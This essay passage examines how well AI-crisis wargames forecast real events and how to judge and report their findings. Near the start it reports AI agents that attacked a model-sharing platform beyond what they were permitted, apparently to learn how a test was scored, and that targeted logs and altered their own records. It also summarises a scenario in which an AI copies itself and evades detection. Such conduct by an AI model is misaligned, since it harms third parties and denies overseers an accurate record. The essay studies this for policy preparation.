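| AI agents carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did | Hit |
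| The attack hits vehicles, robots, water and power around the world | The agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models | Miss |
| Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles | No reported deaths | Miss |
| The agents belong to nobody and spread through networks worldwide | They worked from test environments at OpenAI | Miss |
| They begin to take over factories | They didn't | Miss |
| Nobody knows what the agents want | Investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Miss |

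RAND's scenario had only one hit in six, but that hit was its central idea, and it wasn't an obvious one. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. Nearly all of RAND's misses erred towards a larger and deadlier attack, as one would expect from organisers who wanted a crisis serious enough for the president's advisers.

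Two of the players' concerns were closer to real events than the script was. First, they worried that the government depended on companies for expertise. After the real attack, independent investigators had to work on OpenAI's premises, with information that OpenAI could redact, though they report that it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. Second, the players worried that the AI might have compromised the telephones. The real agents targeted logs, which investigators need just as much.

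RAND's players had worried most about identifying the attacker. RAND reports that they thought a rogue AI might have spread too far for any effective response. In July, the agents' owner was an American company that outsiders could visit, and the difficult questions were why the agents had acted as they did and how they had coordinated. A government that had prepared only to identify the attacker would have had little to do. RAND's next version of the game could start with a known company whose agents have altered their own records.

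This comparison is biased in the exercise's favor in one way, because the break-in is the 2026 event that most resembles the scenario. A fair score would cover all the scenarios RAND has run, of which there are at least nine.

### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises, and its forecasts are easier to score because it gives dates. As of December 2026, its forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 is unresolved. Its two endings split in October 2027, when the leading company decides whether to race on or slow down.

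In the scenario, the leading AI of January 2027 could hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped and wanted to survive. In reality, OpenAI's agents showed some of this hacking six months before that date. But they were trying to do well on a test, and the investigators didn't find that they were trying to escape and survive on their own.

The accuracy of these dates would be little evidence of how good the exercises behind the scenario were, because players don't set the pace of AI progress. The exercises could help predict how presidents, companies and rival governments respond. They can be fairly tested on whether leaders who face a similar situation, even in 2029, make the choices in the story. Someone should write down those choices now, separately from the dates.

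### What players learn

A game that forecasts badly may still teach its players something. Organisers usually ask players at the end whether they found the game useful. That question combines whether they enjoyed it, changed their minds, learned something true and will act on what they learned, and the answers to these can differ.

Most of the available evidence on AI exercises is about players' enjoyment and opinions on the day. For example, players gave high marks to the CIA's game with AI assistants. Such ratings help an organiser decide whether to invite people again, but they can't show what players learned.

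The SIGMA games offer better evidence of players changing their minds, because some of them left records. Schneider and Ganz found that John McCone, the head of the CIA, and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, both wrote that the games had made them less confident about bombing. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, who also took part, dismissed the games as useless and biased. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they focused too much on human emotions and too little on calculations of damage.

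McCone and Ball then drew different lessons. Ball wrote a 67-page paper against bombing, and asked the secretary of state why they were considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. McCone's former assistant told Ford that McCone thought that if the United States did bomb, it should strike suddenly and on a large scale, not gradually. Both conclusions fit a game in which limited bombing had failed. An organiser who asked the two men only whether the game had changed their views would have recorded two successes and missed that they now favoured different policies.

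Ball's doubts may not have come entirely from the game either. He had helped study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany in the Second World War, and had seen part of the report by the officials who examined the question without a game. The players who found the game persuasive may already have had reasons for doubt.

The government as a whole didn't change course. Two CIA officers who had played in April 1964 sent their director a memo attacking the "facile assumptions" of other players about what bombing would achieve. They also thought that American public opinion had been seriously underestimated in the game. Ford knew of no reaction to the memo. Historians haven't settled whether President Johnson saw the game's results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they went beyond McNamara, while a former official told Kempster that the president had probably read them.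 That official, Robert Johnson, had led the study done without a game. He said the results had no effect because policymakers felt they had no alternative, since negotiating would very likely have led to a communist takeover.

Organisers who want a game to change a decision should find out how the decision-maker sees the alternative. If a minister believes that a pause in AI development would hand victory to China, a game that shows the dangers of racing will probably not change her mind, but one that tests whether China would agree to a pause might.

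Knowledge is easier to measure than any of this, but measuring it requires questions with correct answers. After an exercise on an AI crisis, an organiser could ask officials which law lets them order a data centre to shut down and whom they would have to call at the company. In his commentary on Green's experiments, Wright suggested stopping a role-play shortly before the end and asking each player to predict how the real conflict will turn out. If players predict better than people who only read a description of the conflict, they have learned something about it from playing.

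A study of how well a game prepares players should compare them with people who spent the same time on something cheaper. Suppose 40 government offices agree to take part. The organisers pick 20 at random to play a four-hour exercise, and staff in the other 20 spend four hours reading about the same scenario and discussing it. Assigning whole offices keeps players from telling colleagues in the comparison group what happened. Both groups take the same knowledge test a week later and again after three months. After six months, someone who doesn't know which offices played checks which of the 40 have agreed emergency contacts with AI companies. If the readers do as well as the players, the government can use the cheaper reading and discussion instead.

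### Turning a game into forecasts

Players' choices become forecasts only when someone writes them as questions that can be checked against later events. Suppose the officials who played the game about a company's secret lead in AI left convinced that companies would refuse to cooperate. The organisers could test that belief by asking, "Will any AI company based here let government inspectors examine its computing records before 31 December 2027?" This question can be scored because it has a date and an observable event, whereas "Will AI companies cooperate?" is too vague. The organisers also need to name the person or publication that will settle the answer.

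Many findings from games are conditional, such as what China would do if the United States banned all chip exports. Forecasting questions about these should state the condition, and the organisers should drop a question from the scoring if its condition never occurs. It's best to write the questions before play and have everyone answer them before and after.

The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the invented example below, each probability is the average of the officials' answers.

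| Event within a year | Before play | After play | Did it happen? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company lets inspectors examine its computing records | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| An employee of an AI company gives the government evidence of a hidden project | 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| The government takes control of an AI company | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
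| **Average** | | | | **0.15** | **0.10** |

The officials' forecasts improved on average but got much worse on the most dramatic event. They had probably just spent an hour arguing about a takeover, which made it seem more likely.

The share of role-plays that end a certain way can also serve as a forecast. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasters' institute and its publisher. People using their own judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, while 42 per cent of the role-plays ended that way. The parties cancelled the contract. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.77 for judgement and 0.34 for role-play, although both methods gave an agreement the higher probability. One negotiation can't show that 42 per cent was the right probability. Testing that would take many such forecasts.

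A single exercise will never yield enough questions to measure how well games forecast decisions. If organisations such as RAND and the AI Futures Project each published ten questions and the players' probabilities with every exercise, anyone could score the forecasts on several hundred questions within a few years.

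## Judging the findings of a particular exercise

Forecasts take months or years to score, but readers of a new after-action report usually have to decide right away how much of it to believe. Suppose a report includes the finding, "In all four runs, ministers concluded that the government needs the power to shut down data centres." This could be a real discovery about the government, or it could result from how the organisers wrote the game.

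### Seven questions for an after-action report

1. What did the organisers ask? If they asked which new powers the government needs, ministers were bound to name some. The finding means more if ministers tried to shut down a data centre during play and discovered that they couldn't.
2. Who played? Serving officials would probably know whether the power already exists. Students might just have assumed that it doesn't.
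3. Who wrote the scenario and the rules? If the company in the story refuses every request while its AI spreads, a shutdown may be the only move left.
4. Who adjudicated? Perhaps the same facilitator ruled in all four runs that a court order would take a month. The finding then depends on that ruling, which a lawyer could check.
5. How did notes become findings? "Concluded" may mean that the ministers voted, that one of them said it and nobody objected, or that an analyst inferred it a week later.
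6. What varied between the runs? If the organisers rewrote the briefing after the second run to bring out the question of data centres, the last two runs are weaker support.
7. Who paid, and what did they want? A ministry that is already drafting a bill on data centres would welcome this finding. It may still be true, but the reader should look harder at the scenario and the rulings.

If a report doesn't answer most of these questions, its findings are at best topics to investigate.

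### What it means for a game to be valid

Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, call a game valid to the extent that it represents real problems and not artificial ones that the game created. For example, a minister who hesitates because a company threatens to leave the country is responding to a real problem, but one who hesitates because the turn ends in five minutes is responding to an artificial one.

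Social scientists use several more specific terms:

| Term | In plain words | How an AI exercise can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | It looks realistic to people who know the subject | Players found ChatGPT's Russia convincing, but specialists found it too reasonable |
| Construct validity | A measure captures what its name promises | One "stability" score stands for everything the public thinks |
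| Internal validity | The feature that the organisers changed caused the difference | Games with a deadline also had a different story |
| External validity | The result holds for other people and outside the game | A player who starts a war goes home for dinner |
| Reliability | Doing it again gives a similar result | A model that judges freely reverses about one ruling in seven |

Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a rigged game will give the same result every time.

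A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, an association of defence analysts, tried to define validity for wargames in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). Its definition requires that the sponsor's objectives suit a game and shape its design, that people play the game as designed, and that the report on the game is honest and complete. It also requires the sponsor to accept the game as valid. That last condition seems a mistake, because a sponsor who wants an endorsement will accept a bad game that provides one.

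### Faults that a report can hide

Weuve and colleagues, of the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College, listed what can go wrong in each part of a wargame. They call a fault a "pathology" if it keeps the game from meeting its objectives. Designers of cyber wargames later described their struggles with such faults in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021).

A game's rules can contain outdated assumptions. In an essay appended to the catalogue, Rubel recalls a student game in which the air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the computer program gave the commanders' aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, a figure entered before pilots had night-vision goggles. An AI game that reuses a three-year-old table of what AI can do has the same fault.

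Umpires may also "hand wave", letting something happen without checking that it's possible. Rubel accepts this in games about future technology if somebody writes down the assumption. Umpires in AI games do this constantly, for example whenever they let an AI copy itself out of a data centre, so reports on these games should list each instance.

Most games have to finish on schedule, so directors sometimes jump ahead in time. Rubel points out that directors who do this assume decisions the players never made, and that reports rarely if ever mention this. For example, a director who jumps from 2028 to the arrival of AGI skips the players' decision about whether to build it.

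Players can also respond to the game instead of the situation it represents. In a computerised training game, one naval officer noticed that turns became shorter whenever missiles were on their way, so he left his radar off until the turns shortened. In a race game, a team that knows the fourth turn is the last can break a treaty on that turn without facing the consequences. This may be one reason agreements made late in Intelligence Rising did so badly.

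Other faults appear in the analysis. Weuve and colleagues warn against "declaring victory" (announcing that the game validated an idea) because they think games raise issues rather than settle them. They also warn that an impatient sponsor may treat the first quick summary as final. The 2017 working group likewise found that people rarely read the full report and prefer the briefing given straight after play.

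### Millennium Challenge 2002

A $250 million exercise that the US military held in July and August 2002, Millennium Challenge, had some of these faults. It involved 13,500 service members, with real troops in the field and many more forces simulated by computer. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. The scenario was set in 2007. A Blue team of 350 people played the American side, and a Red team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a country that resembled Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, announced beforehand that the exercise was free play and that Red could win.

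*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with a barrage of missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Nineteen American ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes. Kernan told the control team to refloat them.

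Van Riper set out his complaints that August in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He writes that the control team counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because Blue needed the rest to continue. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Later, Blue's planners found they couldn't muster enough force against the troops holding four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two. Blue also couldn't find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

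*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) records Kernan's answers to reporters that September. He said the landings had to go ahead because he had the real transport aircraft for only 36 hours. He attributed the sinkings partly to the simulation. The real ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the program moved the simulated fleet there too, although the Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The command had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, but wished he hadn't used the words "free play".

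Van Riper and Kernan even give different reasons for the same ruling. Van Riper wanted to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. He says the director refused because this didn't fit the character of Red's commander, while Kernan told reporters there was no time to wait for the chemicals to clear.

Kernan also argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. This is a weak defence, because an experiment has to allow a result that counts against the hypothesis. The final report calls Millennium Challenge "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But Zenko quotes an admission in the same report that the controllers restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured Blue's victory. Van Riper was therefore right about the later part of the game.

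Blue's victory is therefore no evidence that the concept works. The sinkings are also poor evidence that a real fleet would have been lost, because the ships were in the wrong place with some of their defences off. Van Riper answers part of this objection in his report. His naval expert found that Blue's simulated missiles couldn't shoot down air-launched missiles, so he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated. Only one more ship survived. He couldn't correct for the fleet's position so easily.

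A less famous finding, that Blue missed a warning of Red's strike, is more reliable because the failure was human and didn't depend on where the computer had put the fleet. On 26 July Red rehearsed the strike with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. An earlier intelligence summary had noted that Red seemed to be practising simultaneous attacks on a valuable ship.

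Neither man was neutral. Zenko notes that Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and set out to expose their shortcomings. Kernan had a command to defend, though he told reporters that two of the four main concepts weren't ready. Outsiders had to wait to compare the accounts. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024), a researcher requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

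### How much repeated runs can show

Millennium Challenge was run only once. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, and all four groups wanted to shut down infected systems. If a share *p* of all such groups would want this, the chance that *n* independent groups all do is *pⁿ*. The 95 per cent lower bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*.

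| Independent runs, all with the same outcome | Lower bound on its true frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 43 | 93% |

A result of four out of four is therefore compatible with an outcome that occurs in slightly less than half of all runs. Mixed results are even less informative. Only one of RAND's four groups realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephones, and the 95 per cent interval for that proportion is about 1 to 81 per cent.

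These figures hold only if the players resemble the people the conclusion is about and the organisers chose the outcome before they saw the results. Suppose note-takers watch for 50 possible outcomes, each of which happens in half of all runs. About three of the 50 will happen in all four runs by chance, and a report that presents only those three will look impressive.

The figures also assume the runs are independent, which they seldom are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues split 43 games among three facilitators, and a facilitator who thinks governments react slowly will probably rule that way in every game. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two games led by the same person. With an average of 14.3 games per facilitator and an assumed correlation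 of 0.3, the divisor is 5, so the 43 games carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent games | Lower bound if all 43 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 59% |
| 1 | 3 | 37% |

The 0.3 is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the facilitators led equal numbers of games and that games led by different people are unrelated. The second assumption is generous, since all three facilitators had helped design the game and used the same rules. The bounds are also rough, because the formula works less well for averages close to 0 or 100 per cent.

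If the correlation between games led by the same facilitator is 0.3, the same three facilitators could lead a thousand more games and still provide no more information than ten independent games. If ten facilitators had shared the original 43 games, those games would have provided as much information as 22 independent ones. An organiser with money for more runs should therefore train new facilitators first. Even with more facilitators, an outcome's frequency in the games cannot be taken as its frequency in reality, because every run shares the designers' assumptions.

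### Changing one feature at a time

Repeated runs show how often something happens, but not why. In experimental wargaming, organisers change one feature of a game and randomly assign groups to the different versions, as in a drug trial. Without random assignment, the senior officials might all end up playing the same version, and their seniority could then explain any difference in results. The political scientists Andrew Reddie, Jacquelyn Schneider and Erik Lin-Greenberg have helped to develop the method.

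In a 2023 study, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer put 580 players through a fictional nuclear crisis. They varied whether a team's nuclear command system was vulnerable to cyberattack and whether the team could launch a cyberattack on the enemy's. Worry about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own cyber weapons was more dangerous because it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The researchers call their design "quasi-experimental", meaning that it falls short of a full experiment.

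The same approach could test whether a shared victory for a verified pause makes an AI race less likely. Suppose ten groups play with that rule and ten without it, and four of the groups with the rule race, compared with nine of those without it. If the rule made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. With only four groups on each side, even a gap as large as one race against four would occur by chance 14 per cent of the time. To detect a smaller effect reliably, such as a fall from 60 to 40 per cent, organisers would need about 95 groups for each version, or more than 1,500 people at eight players per group.

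Two objections to comparing groups are the cost and the loss of free play. To keep groups comparable, organisers usually have to fix the scenario, limit the moves and stop before the stories diverge. This leaves players little room to try something nobody had thought of, which was Schelling's main reason for playing. Weuve and colleagues doubt that it's generally useful to treat games as scientific experiments. They compare good analysis of a game to a historian's work of asking why people made their decisions and what else might have happened.

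Organisers can use free play to find a likely cause and then run a short experiment to test it. For some questions, software makes the experiment easy to run because it can replay the same moves under different rulings, without players who remember the earlier game. Epstein's comparison of adjudication methods is an example.

### The debrief and the report

Weuve and colleagues cite Downes-Martin's observation that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads, and that it disappears unless somebody captures it immediately. An open discussion is a poor way to do this, because the most senior person tends to speak first and the others adjust. It's better to start with ten minutes of silent writing. Each player can answer four questions:

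- What was your most important decision, and which alternative did you reject?
- What did you need to know but couldn't find out, and would the real person have known it?
- Which ruling do you disagree with?
- What did you do only because it was a game?

The facilitator can then begin the discussion with the answers that conflict. The 2017 working group similarly proposed ideas and sorted them in silence before any debate.

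That group also found that reports sometimes present ideas as the players' findings when they didn't come from play. Organisers can avoid this by reporting four things separately:

| Part of the record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What players did | Three of four groups ordered the company to suspend its AI agents |
| Why they said they did it | Two groups feared more deaths, and one wanted to look decisive |
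| What the adjudicator ruled | The company obeyed within an hour |
| What the organisers infer | Governments will act before they know the cause of an attack |

A reader can accept the first three and still reject the last, since three groups are a small basis for a claim about governments.

The organisers should publish the scenario, the role descriptions, the rules and any changes between runs. Epstein also recommends an "adjudication statement", a paragraph on how the judging worked. It might read: "One facilitator, who also wrote the rules, decided 41 actions by judgement and 19 by dice. A second person checked the log and disagreed with six rulings. The finding about nationalisation depends on two of those six."

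Players should see a draft and be able to add objections that the organisers print unedited. Van Riper's report is a good model for a dissent, whatever one thinks of his conclusions, because its detail is much more useful to a reader than the word "rigged". For most of the restrictions on Red, he gives the controllers' reason and rates the effect on the results. For example, he calls the lack of independent journalists in the game a minor problem and the loss of a free-thinking enemy a very significant one.

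Players may hold back if they know their employer will read the report, so organisers can leave out names and still give the number of players from each profession. If the record contains something dangerous, such as a workable plan for stealing an AI model, an outside reviewer can read the full version and state publicly whether the published one represents it fairly.

### When the decision comes first

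A sponsor can also use a game to justify a decision already made. In Unified Vision 2001, the year before Millennium Challenge, the control team told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. According to Zenko, the command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts.

Rubel describes a subtler method: the sponsor works out the plans and results beforehand and invites hand-picked people to discuss them. He doubts that anyone can fix this while large budgets and careers depend on the outcome, and suggests an inspector general for wargames. The game's director is in a poor position to resist. Downes-Martin writes in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that the director has to manage three stakeholders, including the sponsor, from the design to the final report.

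Half of the 2017 working group worked on how to design a game that deceives a decision-maker. Its members suggested choosing players with known biases, letting the sponsor lead Blue (the friendly side), leaving out anything that would defeat the favored idea, and hiding the calculations in software that nobody can inspect. They think some people who do this sincerely believe they are right and want to exclude anything that might contradict them. That danger is high in AI policy, where many sponsors were sure of the answer long before they commissioned a game.

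The group proposed 29 safeguards, such as an outside board with the power to reject assumptions. It also recommended putting the sponsor on the Red team, which gives the sponsor a reason to look for weaknesses in the idea. Less wisely, it advised designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor accepts the results. The group added that these preconceptions mustn't drive the design, but a designer would find it hard to follow both pieces of advice.

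Umpires sometimes change a game's results without being ordered to. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recounts that Japanese umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers in a game before the Battle of Midway because they didn't want to offend the officers who had planned it. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

A sponsor may honestly use a game to demonstrate a policy, as long as the report calls it a demonstration. If the sponsor claims to be testing the policy, the organisers should ask before play which result would change the decision, and check that the rules allow that result. Suppose a minister has already announced a national AGI project, and the rules give China a new discovery every turn unless the project goes ahead. No result could then count against the project. If the minister can't name a result that would make her cancel the project,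 she should argue for it openly without running the game.
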